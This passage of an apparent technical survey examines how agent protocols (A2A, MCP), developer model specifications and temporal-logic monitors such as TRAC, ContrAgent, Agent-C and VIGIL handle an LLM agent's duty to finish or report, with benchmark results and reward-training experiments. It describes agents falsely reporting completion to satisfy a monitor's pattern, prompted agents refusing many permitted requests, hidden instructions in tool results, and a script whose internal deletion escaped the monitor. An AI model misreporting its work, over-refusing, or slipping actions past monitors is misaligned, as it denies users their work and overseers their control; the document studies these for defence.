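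The same safety property is also too weak in the ordinary case. It requires the host to have *invoked* every sub-task before responding, but doesn't require any of them to have finished. The host could start the comparison and write "done" a second later without violating the property.

Another property is described in words as meaning that the host can always reach a state in which it replies. Its formula, `EF response`, requires only that some path from the starting state leads to a reply, so a host that can also reach a dead end can still satisfy it. "Always possible" would be `AG EF response`, which requires that a reply remain reachable from every state the host can get into. This is still weaker than requiring a reply, because the host may have the option at every step and never take it.

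A model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, is good at finding conflicts of this kind. Allegrini and colleagues did not run one or verify any running system. In their case study, they match properties to four points in the architecture where an attacker might interfere, and they assume that the component that vets outside agents and tools works correctly. They leave deriving models from real code to future work. The paper is best read as a draft specification, which is useful because writing the rules down makes the conflicts visible.

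### Agent2Agent: what an agent owes its caller

The two protocols that Allegrini and colleagues draw on are in use, and both use standard terms to state what they require of software developers. "Must" marks an absolute requirement, "should" marks one that a developer may set aside for a good reason, and "may" marks something optional.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which came from Google, lets one agent or program give work to another. If the migration's operator uses it, the operator's software is the client and the migration agent is the server. Under version 1.0.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a task ends when it is completed, fails, is cancelled or is rejected. It can also be interrupted because the agent needs input or needs the client to authenticate. The agent can use these states to report that it is blocked, whether it needs help or has given up.

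By default, a client that sends a message waits for the answer, and the agent's side must not return until the task has ended or been interrupted. This rule is a safety property because it forbids returning too early but does not require the task to end. An agent that never finishes and never returns complies with it. In the terms used earlier for "until", the rule has the safety part but not the liveness part.

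The client can instead ask for an immediate return. It then gets a task still in progress, and the specification makes it "the caller's responsibility" to find out what happens next. (Another passage says that sending a message must always return immediately, which is hard to reconcile with waiting as the default.) The caller has three ways to follow the task.

It can poll, which means repeatedly asking for the task's current state. If the agent is still working, it truthfully answers "working", no matter how long it has taken.

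An optional stream starts with the task, continues with zero or more updates, and must close when the task ends. The duty to close is a response obligation triggered by the end of the task, so it never applies to a task that doesn't end. The specification also requires the implementation to give immediate feedback on progress. A developer could read this as a duty to check in, but the specification explicitly allows a stream with no updates.

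A client can also register an address for push notifications. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the same protocol, lists streaming and push notifications as optional agent capabilities. If an agent supports push notifications, the server decides when to send them, according to the guide *Streaming and Asynchronous Operations for Long-Running Tasks*, typically when the task ends or needs input. An agent stuck in a livelock reaches neither point, so the client may never receive a notification.

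A client can also request a list of its tasks. The server must put the most recently updated tasks first, and the client can filter for tasks updated after a given time. Both features make it easy to follow recent activity, but an operator looking for a task that has stopped updating has to start from the end of the list.

A2A's designers wanted it to handle very long tasks and tasks that wait for people, and a general protocol has no way to determine whether a job should take a minute or a week. It makes sense for the client to choose the deadline, because it has more information about the job and is the one affected by delay. But somebody does then have to choose one, because the protocol won't alert the operator when a task is late.

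### Model Context Protocol: what a tool owes the agent

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools. The program surrounding the agent is the client and the tool is the server, so the duties MCP sets concern the assumption that tool calls eventually return.

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends but does not require a timeout for every request, and the client chooses the limit. If no answer arrives in time, the client should cancel the request and stop waiting. This is a bounded response, and it frees the agent to report a hung command.

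The Model Context Protocol lets a server send the client progress notices while a tool runs, at any frequency or not at all. The progress value must increase with each notice, even if the total is unknown. This rule prevents a server from repeating the same value, but the server can still report increasing values while it repeatedly rolls back the same table.

The designers seem to have foreseen this, and two of their rules deal with empty compliance more directly than any others in these protocols. A client may restart its timeout whenever a progress notice arrives, because the notice implies that work is happening, but it should also enforce a maximum total time that no notice can extend. For the migration, the program might allow ten minutes between notices and four hours in total. The first limit catches a copy command that has died, and the second catches one that only appears to be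 working.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed some duties. It dropped `ping`, a request that either side could use to check that the other was still responding, and the means of resuming a broken response stream. If the connection drops, the answer to that request is lost, and the client must send the request again as a new one. This is a response obligation on the client, with no deadline. The server should stop work on the first request, but it might not have done so when the second arrives, and could then be working on two copies of the same table at once.

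The same revision moved long-running tasks out of the core protocol and into an optional extension, which works only if both the client and the server support it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server can answer a tool call with a task identifier instead of a result. The client then polls for the status until the task is completed, failed or cancelled, whereas the older design had a method that blocked until the result was ready.

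| Duty | Who owes it | Strength | Form | Room for deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a status request | Server | Must | Response | "Working" is a valid answer for as long as the task is running |
| Keep asking until the task ends or the client cancels it | Client | Should | Recurrence, until the task ends | The server only suggests an interval |
| Answer the server's questions | Client | Should | Response | No time limit |
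| Acknowledge a cancellation | Server | Must | Response | The server need not stop the work |
| Treat the task as dead once it expires | Either side | May | Optional bounded response | The server can change the expiry time or set none |

The recurrence duty in the table falls on the client. The server must answer each of the client's requests, but it has no further obligation to the client if the requests stop. It may push status updates to clients that subscribe to them, but it doesn't have to, and the extension does not support progress notices for tasks.

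Suppose the migration agent asks a tool to copy the customer table. The server returns a task with a suggested polling interval of five seconds and an expiry time of one hour, both taken from one of the extension's examples. The copy hangs. Over the next hour, the client polls 720 times and receives the status "working" each time. After that, the client may give up on the task and the server may mark it as failed, but neither is required to.

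The other duties have no deadline, and the expiry time doesn't reliably supply one. It can be null, meaning the task never expires, and the server may change it while the task is running. A server could give every task an hour and keep extending it every fifty minutes without breaking the rules.

A result can also be lost after its task expires. The hour runs from the task's creation, and afterwards the server may delete the task at any time. If the copy finishes but the agent's program has crashed and doesn't restart until eight, the server may reply that it can't find the task. The operator can't tell from that reply alone whether the copy succeeded. The extension recommends that clients save their task identifiers so that they can resume after a crash, but this helps only if the server still has the task.

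A task can be marked "completed" even when the tool failed, because a task counts as failed only if the error occurred in the protocol itself. If the copy tool runs, finds the disk full and returns an error message, the server must mark the task as completed and put the error in the result. A monitor that treats "completed" as `done_report` would record this copy as a success, so it has to read the result too.

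Neither protocol checks that an agent does its job. The closest thing to a monitor is the client's timeout, which applies only to single requests. An agent can get a prompt answer to every tool call, have everything it needs to finish the migration, and still never send its report.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers' documents set requirements for the model itself, in prose. Since September 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, has required the model to act within an agreed scope of autonomy. The scope should specify which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, how people can give clarifications or approvals along the way, and when the model's autonomy ends, for example at a certain time or when the task is complete.

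For the migration, the operator and the agent might agree that the agent asks before it deletes anything and stops work at six in the morning. The first rule is a safety property, and an agent that neither asks nor deletes obeys it. The second has a deadline, but it only requires the agent to have stopped by then. The surrounding program can enforce this by ending the run, and an agent that has been idle since midnight also complies. So the operator could agree to a careful scope of this kind and still hear nothing from the agent by morning. Adding "send me a message by six, whether or not you have finished" would fix this. It would clearly belong among the scope's arrangements for oversight, but the general rule leaves it to the parties to think of including it.

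Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, puts more emphasis on how much time an agent can waste by stopping for human input on a long autonomous task. Claude should look for reasonable ways to avoid this, such as finding a way to ask a person a question or making its choices clear and reversible, and should keep working productively in the meantime. The exception is a potentially destructive action, because the moment just before one is when a pause is most likely to be worth the lost time.

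This advice partly closes the loophole of the unanswered question, because Claude should keep working while it waits. But the passage is hard to turn into a formula. "Look for reasonable ways" gives a monitor no definite response to check for and no deadline for the search to succeed. An agent that can't reach anybody and has run out of safe work has to judge for itself when to say so.

The constitution also says that if Claude notices that no human is aware a process is still running, or that more and more activity is building up around a settled question, it is fine and good to bring the work to an orderly close, or at least to seek human attention before continuing. This passage addresses livelock, which few of the other documents mention. It is close to a response obligation, `G(unattended → F(closed ∨ attention_sought))`, but "fine and good" encourages the response without strictly requiring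 it. The trigger also depends on what Claude notices, which doesn't appear in a trace of messages and tool calls. A monitor could instead use a threshold chosen by a person, such as six hours without a human message.

The instructions for Persistent mode in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, come closer to the check-in duty. According to reports from August and September 2026, they cover the agent's goal, status, completion criteria and next check-in, and call for silence when nothing has changed.

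Completion criteria make a report of "done" easier to test. Stating a time for the next check-in turns an open-ended recurrence into a series of bounded responses, each of which a program can check by comparing the promised time with the clock. This achieves less if the agent can choose any time it likes, because it can then meet every promised time while making each interval longer than the last, like the agent that gets more reward by checking in ever more rarely.

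The rule about silence helps because an operator who gets "still working" every ten minutes soon stops reading and will then miss the message that matters. In temporal logic, the rule replaces a recurrence property, `GF message`, with a response property, `G(change → F message)`. But an agent in a livelock may see no change to report, and a crashed agent can't report anything, so to the operator both look like an agent waiting for a slow server.

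Separating check-ins from messages to the operator could remove this ambiguity while still sparing the operator routine messages. At each check-in, the agent would send a heartbeat with its table count to a program, which would wake the operator only if a heartbeat failed to arrive or the count had stopped rising for too long. MCP tasks already have a field for the time of the last update.

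## Experiments on checking: temporal monitors for LLM agents

The proofs about monitors assume that a program can tell which propositions each event makes true. This is the first practical problem with LLM agents, because the events are messages, shell commands and scripts. Several research groups have now built complete monitors and tested them on real agent runs.

Alamdari and colleagues developed TRAC, and Xiao and colleagues developed ContrAgent. Li and colleagues built VIGIL for agents that use skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that vendors publish for agents. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks tool calls as the model generates them.

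All four systems can express a duty to act, but their experiments mostly test prohibitions and rules about the order of actions. The experiments are good evidence that temporal monitors work on LLM agents, but weak evidence that a monitor can make an agent submit an overdue report.

### From text to propositions

TRAC uses an LLM to label events. After each action, this labelling model receives the text and a proposition and decides whether the action makes the proposition true. Ordinary code then progresses the formula. In the migration, the labelling model might read "customer table copied, moving on to orders" and have to decide whether that counts as a report.

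At this point ContrAgent uses only fixed tests of tool calls and text patterns, with no model, so the same trace always gets the same verdict. The weakness is that text patterns match wording rather than meaning. If the pattern for `blocked_report` is the word "blocked", the monitor misses "I can't continue because the disk is full" and wrongly accepts "no longer blocked".

Agent-C reads only tool calls, their results and the state of the tools, but some rules depend on what a user has said, such as a rule that the user must confirm a change before it is made. For these rules, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which only records the user's approval in the trace. The agent makes that call, so the trace contains the agent's claim that the user agreed.

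VIGIL converts each tool call into an event with an action name, named arguments, a success or error status and a shortened output. When Li and colleagues removed the step that extracts arguments from commands and scripts, the share of violations that VIGIL detected fell from 95.8% to 63.9%.

An LLM also translates each skill's written rules into VIGIL's formulas, and it may use only actions, argument names and values that occur in the run. This stops it from inventing terms, but it causes a problem for duties to act, which an agent breaks by not acting. If the migration agent never sends a message, the run may contain no "send message" action for the rule to name. In VIGIL's formal language, a missing term matches nothing, so the duty correctly counts as unmet. But the implementation reports rules it can't connect to the run as unsupported, so the operator might see an unsupported rule reported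 instead of a violation.

In TRAC's tests, the labelling models were 98% or 99% accurate in one environment, between 87% and 99% in another, and only 77% to 79% in the third. In the third, a model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that the difficulty lay in the task or the prompt, perhaps because some of the facts depended on earlier actions.

Labelling errors affect duties and prohibitions differently. Suppose the labelling model has a 1% chance at each step of mislabelling an ordinary progress message as a report, and that these errors are independent. Over 200 steps, it makes at least one such error with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. One is enough for the monitor to mark `F report` as satisfied and stop checking for the real report, so it raises no alarm if the report never comes. If the model instead mislabels a harmless command as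 a forbidden deletion, the monitor raises a false alarm, which the operator can investigate.

When a monitor takes its propositions directly from tool calls, missing rules can cause more missed violations than misread events do. Xiao and colleagues applied ContrAgent's rules to 5,435 recorded runs in which customer-service agents had broken procedure, and the rules caught 75.1% of them. Giving the monitor a perfect reading of its most influential proposition raised that only to 75.4%. The researchers attribute the remaining quarter to violations that their rules did not cover.

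Translating a rule into a formula can also change its meaning. One specification restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the LLM that drafted VIGIL's formula dropped the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

### Asking a model to judge the whole log

An operator could skip the formulas, give an LLM the log and the rules in English, and ask which rules the agent broke. Alamdari and colleagues compared this approach with TRAC in three text environments. In IPC-Trucks, a logistics puzzle from a planning competition, the agent delivers 20 packages with one truck. In TextWorld it cooks a meal, and in ScienceWorld it carries out a task with a thermometer. Several LLM agents received the rules before attempting the tasks but still sometimes broke them.

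The simplest judge received only the rules and the log. A second version also received examples of compliance and violation for each rule, and a third received those examples plus a correct list of the propositions that were true at each step. The experiment scored every method over 40 runs by F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the violations and raises few false alarms.

TRAC with an LLM as labeller had the highest F1 in all three environments. Even small labelling models inside TRAC outperformed the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges the correct lists of propositions did not reliably help them, so misreading single events can't have been their only problem. They also had trouble following a pattern over time.

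The answer key for this comparison came from running TRAC itself with perfect labels. If a formula misstates its English rule, the same error appears in TRAC's verdicts and in the key, so a judge that reads the English correctly is marked wrong. The comparison shows that TRAC is better at applying the formulas, but it can't show whether the formulas match the English rules.

A second experiment isolated the effect of the distance between events. The traces were lists of random observations, such as a red oval beside a deer, so that they were easy to label and the models couldn't rely on knowing which events usually follow others. The simpler of two rules required event A to occur and event B to occur at some later step, with a gap of 1 to 1,000 steps between them. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 steps and fell to nearly random guessing. Frontier models stayed accurate on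 this rule, but they declined in the same way on a more complex one that allowed 16 alternative sequences of events. Accuracy also fell as the number of rules grew from 1 to 20. Adding a precise English wording or the LTL formula did not reliably help.

The migration has this kind of gap, because the operator assigns the job at the first step and the report may come hundreds of steps later.

These results are somewhat dated, because the auditing tests used models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, and the judges in the distance tests had to answer without tools. A current model could write a short script to search the log, which would amount to building a monitor, and Alamdari and colleagues suggest studying this approach.

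VIGIL's evaluation includes a newer judge, Claude Opus 4.6. On 152 labelled agent runs, 72 of which contained a violation, the judge found 48 violations and raised five false alarms, for an F1 score of 76.8%. VIGIL found 69 and raised eight false alarms, for an F1 score of 92.6%. AgentSpec and Progent, two guardrails that assess one call at a time, scored 57.6% and 50.3%. The advantage of tracking the whole run therefore persisted with a stronger judge. On two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL led the best alternative by less than half a percentage point.

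### What happens to a duty that is still open

The four systems differ most in how they treat a response obligation whose response has not yet come.

| System | While the run continues | When the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| TRAC | Gives the verdict "not violated or satisfied yet" | Gives the same verdict |
| ContrAgent | Keeps the contract "active" | Asks the agent for the response, then records a failure if it doesn't come |
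| Agent-C | Permits any call that leaves some way to comply | Ends the run in an error state |
| VIGIL | Waits | Records a violation |

TRAC uses the same three verdicts for finished logs as for live runs, so it can't report a violation of the paper's own example, that a recipient must eventually pay an invoice, however old the log is. An auditor who knows that a log is complete can easily fix this by evaluating the remaining formula as finite-trace LTL. The tests with random observations already do this in effect, because they check whether a *complete* trace satisfies "eventually".

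ContrAgent has the most developed treatment. Each of its contracts pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee by the agent. The assumption may use only propositions that the environment decides, such as tool results, user input and permissions. A contract for the migration could be:

- assumption: `G ¬channel_error`
- guarantee: `G(task → F report)`

If the messaging tool returns an error, the assumption has failed and the contract becomes "idle", which excuses the agent. A single error would excuse it for the whole night, so a careful author would write something narrower. If the agent can no longer meet the guarantee, the contract moves to "fail". Otherwise it stays "active", whether the agent has reported or still owes a report.

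If the session ends before the agent has sent the report, ContrAgent sends the agent a message asking for it. If the agent doesn't respond, the contract fails. The message gives the agent a second chance if it forgot, and leaves a record if it ignores the request.

ContrAgent is stricter when a response is due at the very next action, because it tells the agent which tool to call and rejects any other call. The agent can still stop, and then the monitor can only record the failure. This is Schneider's limit on enforcement, and it also appears in the results. In the healthcare part of one benchmark, the agent completed 83% of permitted requests with ContrAgent and 90% without it. Xiao and colleagues report that the agent didn't try again after the monitor blocked its call, although it was free to and had been told why the call was blocked.

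Agent-C's language has an `After` rule, which can require the agent to close every file it opens. Before each call, a solver checks whether the run could still end in compliance after that call. If the agent tries to finish with a required call outstanding, Agent-C ends the run in an error state and returns no final text. The system's theorem guarantees that every run that ends in the *safe* state complies with the rules, but not that a run will reach that state. If the model fails to produce a permitted call within a set number of attempts, Agent-C records an error message and the loop continues. Recording an error breaks no rule, so in principle a run could consist entirely of error messages.

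`After` rules are also weaker than Agent-C's `Before` rules because they can't refer to the result of the later call, which doesn't exist yet when the solver does its check. A `Before` rule can refer to the result of the earlier call, so it can require that the user's login succeeded. An `After` rule can make the agent call a reporting tool, but it can't require that the message arrived.

VIGIL offers three kinds of duty: a response at any later point, a response within a set number of events, and a condition that must hold for the final version of something. The third suits a rule that the agent must validate a file after editing it. If the agent edits the file five times, only the final edit needs validation. VIGIL can block a forbidden call before it takes effect, but it has no call to block when a run ends with a duty unmet.

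Under all four systems, an agent whose run never ends can still keep an open-ended duty pending.

### What the enforcement experiments measured

ContrAgent's main result comes from SOPBench, which tests whether agents follow written procedures in seven customer-service domains. "Success" is the share of permitted requests that the agent completes, and "safety" is the share of forbidden requests that end with the forbidden action blocked. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks in each domain.

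| Condition | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Agent with the procedure in its prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second LLM checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The rise in safety from 32% to 98% overstates the monitor's effect, because the unguarded agent had never seen the procedure. A fairer comparison is with the agent that had the procedure in its prompt. ContrAgent scored only four points higher than that agent on safety but 26 points higher on success, because the prompted agent refused many requests that the procedure allowed. On a weaker model, the prompted agent's safety fell to 45% while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%, but ContrAgent's success fell to 68%. The monitor can stop a weak agent from doing the wrong thing, but the agent still has to complete the request itself.

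SOPBench does measure whether agents finish their work, then, but the contracts do little to make them finish. The other three benchmarks in the same paper have even less to do with duties to act:

- AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in tool results, and ContrAgent blocks the calls that follow from them.
- R-Judge asks an evaluator to recognise unsafe behaviour in recorded conversations.
- τ²-bench supplies customer-service conversations, which ContrAgent scored against 37 rules about tool names, arguments and the order of calls.

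None of the four gives a separate result for response obligations. The ContrAgent paper doesn't give the rate at which agents supply a missing report when ContrAgent prompts them for it at the end of a session, which would be the most useful number for an operator.

Some of the hidden instructions in AgentDojo are a kind of attack on liveness, because they only distract the agent from its task. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and these included the distractions. A monitor with a contract requiring the agent to finish or report could at least have detected that the original task was unfinished.

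The τ²-bench results show that a single prohibition can greatly lower a compliance score. Claude 3.7 reached the correct outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but it broke at least one rule on every one of those tasks. The main cause was a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the model's fully compliant scores rose from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

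Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Every run with Agent-C conformed to the policy. They reported conformance separately from "utility", the share of tasks that the agent both completed and handled according to policy.

| Model and domain | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
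| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% | 26% | 53% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 still failed more than half of the airline tasks with perfect conformance, so an agent can follow every rule without completing the task. The rise in utility is also hard to interpret, because a run that finishes the task but breaks a rule counts as zero. Part of the gain may come from making successful runs compliant rather than from finishing more tasks.

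### Rules that look only at the past

Many agent monitors use rules that refer only to what has already happened. Past-time temporal logic has an operator for this, O ("once"), where `O p` means p holds now or held at some earlier position. The rule that the agent must make a backup before deleting anything is then `G(delete → O backup)`.

A monitor can give a final verdict on such rules before the agent's call goes through, without waiting for the run to end. When the agent proposes a deletion, for example, the monitor needs to have stored only whether a backup has occurred. By a classical result, every safety property expressible in LTL can be written as "always" followed by a condition on the past. A language restricted to past conditions can therefore express the safety half of a specification but not the liveness half. FORGE has this restriction, so its policies can't require a follow-up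 action.

With a clock, past-time rules can also express deadlines, such as a rule that no more than thirty minutes may pass since the last check-in. ContrAgent's implementation can test how much time has passed since a given event. But it updates its formulas only when the agent acts, so the monitor would have to treat clock ticks as events too in order to detect that an agent has gone silent.

The rules that these papers print give a rough idea of how strongly the field leans towards prohibitions. TRAC's auditing experiment used 36 rules: 27 for the trucks, four for cooking and five for the science task. Only four of the 36 require a later action:

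- After taking an item, the agent must examine it at the next step.
- After taking the knife, it must cut something within four steps.
- After opening a door, it must go through the door at the next step.
- After entering a room, it must look around at the next step.

All four have short deadlines, which formally makes them safety properties. The agent's own actions trigger all four. An agent that did nothing would satisfy all 36 rules.

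The examples in the other papers also mostly restrict what an agent does rather than require it to act eventually. Xiao and colleagues illustrate their logic with four kinds of rule, and an agent can break each of them only by doing something, such as making a third transfer when the limit is two. Agent-C's two worked examples require a login before access to an order and a permitted payment method for a refund. Of the four requirements in VIGIL's main example, three are that some step come earlier and one fixes a sampling rate. Four papers are a small sample, and their examples may differ from the rules users write. Customer-service policies, which supply much of the test material, also consist largely of preconditions.

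The clearest real case of a missing duty comes from VIGIL's study of published skills. Li and colleagues examined 216 runs with skills from companies such as NVIDIA, Databricks and Anthropic, and confirmed violations in 34 of them. NVIDIA's instructions for Slurm, a program that schedules jobs on shared computers, set no limit on retries, so the agent repeatedly resubmitted the GPU job when an evaluation failed. Li and colleagues call this a missing liveness specification, and NVIDIA acknowledged that the cost was a real concern.

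A limit on retries would be a safety property. The underlying liveness requirement is that the agent eventually either gets a successful evaluation or reports that it can't. Adding only the limit would stop the spending, but the agent could quit without telling anyone.

### Predicting that a duty will be missed

A monitor that can't prove an agent has broken a duty might still estimate that the agent is unlikely to meet it. At each step, the predictive version of TRAC samples several possible three-step continuations from the model and counts how many break a rule. If the estimated risk is too high, it intervenes in one of three ways. It can generate five alternative actions and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations, add a reminder to the prompt that states the remaining formula in plain English, or hand the next step to a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow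 the rules.

Alamdari and colleagues tested this in the same three environments, with 40 runs for each method. For every combination of model and environment, at least one kind of intervention reduced the violation rate without significantly reducing task performance. In the science environment, four of the eight rules required a particular action at the next step, so the results are some evidence that a reminder or a substitute can get an agent to perform a short-term duty.

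The method doesn't apply directly to a duty to report that has no deadline. It estimates the probability that the verdict will become "violated", and for `G(task → F report)` that probability is always zero, because no finite continuation can violate the duty. A monitor would have to estimate the probability of the report instead. Three steps are also far too few for a job that takes all night.

Xiao and colleagues briefly describe ProbGuard, which estimates future risk from a learned model of the agent's behaviour and intervenes when the risk passes a threshold. Such a model could in principle also estimate the chance that the agent meets a duty. If the model gives the probability of moving from each state to the next, the chance of ever reaching a "reported" state can be calculated in the same way as the chance of reaching a dangerous state.

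Suppose past migrations show that, at each step, a working agent sends its report with probability 0.02, stops without reporting with probability 0.005, and otherwise carries on. The chance that it ever reports is 0.02 / 0.025, or 80%. The chance that it reports within the next 100 steps is 0.8 × (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰), or about 74%. Now suppose the agent has just hit the same error three times, and that from this state the two probabilities are 0.002 and 0.003. The chance that it ever reports has dropped to 40%, and the surrounding program could ask the agent whether it is blocked.

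The estimate would be only as good as the record it is based on. A new model or server could change all the probabilities, and rare events cause the same problem here as in training. But the estimate doesn't need to be very accurate to trigger a reminder, since an unnecessary question adds only one message for the agent.

### When the report is false

In all four systems, the duty counts as fulfilled once the monitor detects a matching response. If ContrAgent's pattern for a report is "migration complete", an agent can satisfy the contract by writing those words when the database is only half copied. The request at the end of the session may even encourage this, because an agent that has run out of ideas can learn from it exactly which response the monitor will accept.

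Preconditions, which these systems handle best, offer a partial remedy. In Agent-C, the operator could make the report a tool call, `report_done`, and forbid the agent to call it until a comparison of the two databases returns a match. The operator could write a similar rule in ContrAgent or VIGIL. It would still be hard to catch an agent that falsely claims to be blocked.

The remedy also depends on the monitor seeing the individual actions that a tool call carries out. In one violation that VIGIL missed, the agent ran a script called `secure_archive.py`, which wrote an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file without the integrity check that the policy required between those two steps. The trace recorded only a single tool call, not the steps inside the script.

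## Experiments on training: rewarding compliance with temporal rules

A monitor doesn't change the model, so an agent that forgets its report tonight is just as likely to forget it tomorrow. Training could make the agent less likely to forget. If a program can score a finished run against temporal rules, that score can also serve as a reward. A few experiments have tried this with LLM agents, but they mostly reward following procedures or avoiding forbidden actions, and rarely reward reporting or checking in. In one experiment that gave no reward for reporting, reports to humans almost disappeared in two of three test scenarios.

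### The AgentLTL score

The most complete attempt comes from Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*. Their language applies finite-trace LTL to a list of tool calls, each with its arguments and result. A rule can also range over data in the trace, so a single rule can cover every file the agent opened. One of their examples is a response obligation:

`G(search → F cite)`

After every search, the agent must eventually make a citation. An agent that never searches also satisfies the rule.

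AgentLTL defines the built-in proposition `Called(cite)` as true if the agent cites anything at any point in the run, so a citation made before the search would count. To require that the citation come after the search, the rule needs an ordering proposition or a custom one that reads the position in the trace.

Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is the share of the total weight that the run satisfies:

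`C = 1 − (weight of broken rules) / (weight of all rules)`

Here is how the score might work for the database migration, with weights that the benchmark uses for rules of each kind.

| Rule | Weight | Agent that does the work but never reports | Agent that only reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, copy, comparison and report occur in that order | 4 | broken | broken |
| The first backup comes before the first copy | 3 | met | broken |
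| The first copy comes before the first comparison | 3 | met | broken |
| There is exactly one report | 3 | broken | met |
| The copy goes to the new server | 1.5 | met | broken |
| Score | 14.5 in total | 0.52 | 0.21 |

An idle agent scores 0 because AgentLTL's ordering rules fail if either call is missing, whereas it would satisfy every rule in TRAC's auditing experiment. But the score depends heavily on the weights. The silent agent gets more than half marks, which might be too high for an operator who needs the report.

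During a run, AgentLTL checks each proposed call only against rules that can be permanently violated partway through, and it scores "eventually" rules after the run. This limits it as a monitor but matters much less in training, where every run ends and is scored afterwards.

### Warning an agent or ending its run

Elkoussy and Perez first used the rules to control seven models without training them. The benchmark has twelve kinds of workflow, and its tools do integer arithmetic and have names like `tool_a`. In one workflow, the agent calls a tool on 1, 2, 3 and so on, adds even results once and odd results twice, and stops when the total reaches a target. If the target is 10 and the first two results are 2 and 5, the total is 2 + 5 + 5 = 12, so the agent should stop. Correct runs take 2 to 50 calls.

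Each model made 360 runs in each of three settings. In the first, nothing interfered. In the second, the monitor blocked a call that broke a rule and sent a warning, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. In the third, the monitor also blocked calls, but ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Compliance: no control | Warning | Termination | Accuracy: no control | Warning | Termination |
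|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 51% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 43% | 40% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 56% | 79% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 94% | 71% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 83% | 77% | 60% |

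Warnings raised compliance for five of the seven models but accuracy for only two. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often reached the right answer without following the procedure, and its accuracy fell by 23 points when the monitor interfered. Elkoussy and Perez describe termination as the worst setting for four models, but in their tables it is the worst for three by compliance and for five by accuracy. Average accuracy across all seven was 65% without control, 67% with warnings and 52% with termination.

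Ending a run makes sense when an agent breaks a prohibition, because it prevents further harm, but it also stops the agent from doing anything it is still required to do. If the migration agent tries three times to delete a table that has no backup and the monitor ends the run, the table is safe, but the agent can no longer send the operator the report it owes. Elkoussy and Perez warn that termination can also leave the work in a bad state if the agent is halfway through a series of changes that belong together.

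A warning at least leaves the agent able to act, and it helps if the warning explains the problem. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guardrail on five Qwen models. Four of them had higher task success when the guardrail told them which rule they had broken and gave a hint than when it only refused. *Soteria* verifies a plan before the run starts, so that the agent has something to return to when the monitor blocks a call. Its task success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative.

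*MENTOR* (2026) keeps agents from stopping too early, the opposite of forced termination. Its agents end a run by calling a tool named `done`, and the monitor blocks that call while the task is incomplete. But, as with GitHub's unattended mode, the agent also needs a permitted way to end the run with the task marked as blocked.

### Training a small model on the score

For the training experiment, Elkoussy and Perez used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters. The model attempted each task 16 times, and the training algorithm made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward had three parts:

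`R = 0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × answer + 0.25 × similarity`

The answer part was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for anything else. The similarity part compared the agent's calls with a known correct sequence. It was e⁻ᵈ, where d is the sum of 1 for each missing, extra or wrong tool and 0.5 for each right tool with wrong arguments. A run with one extra call and one right tool with wrong arguments therefore got e⁻¹·⁵, or about 0.22, for this part.

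Rewards include partial credit because complete success is rare on long tasks. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration* (2026) notes that if each of T steps succeeds with probability p, the whole run succeeds with probability pᵀ. At 90% per step, a ten-step run succeeds 35% of the time and a fifty-step run 0.5% of the time, so an agent rewarded only for complete success would almost never receive a reward on the longer run.

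The training set had only 300 examples, built from 15 simplified workflows that mostly needed three to seven calls. Elkoussy and Perez then tested the model on new instances of these workflows, with and without an extra call at the start or end, on two patterns kept out of training, and on familiar patterns with new tool names. They also ran the full benchmark.

| Test | Accuracy before → after | Compliance before → after | Average tool calls before → after |
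|---|---|---|---|
| New instances (83) | 5% → 68% | 0.56 → 0.85 | 5.1 → 5.0 |
| New instances, some with extra calls (100) | 12% → 46% | 0.62 → 0.77 | 6.2 → 5.6 |
| Unseen patterns (39) | 8% → 46% | 0.63 → 0.80 | 6.3 → 5.8 |
| New tool names (39) | 23% → 62% | 0.65 → 0.77 | 5.2 → 5.7 |
| Full benchmark (360) | 13% → 57% | 0.56 → 0.78 | 50.5 → 9.1 |

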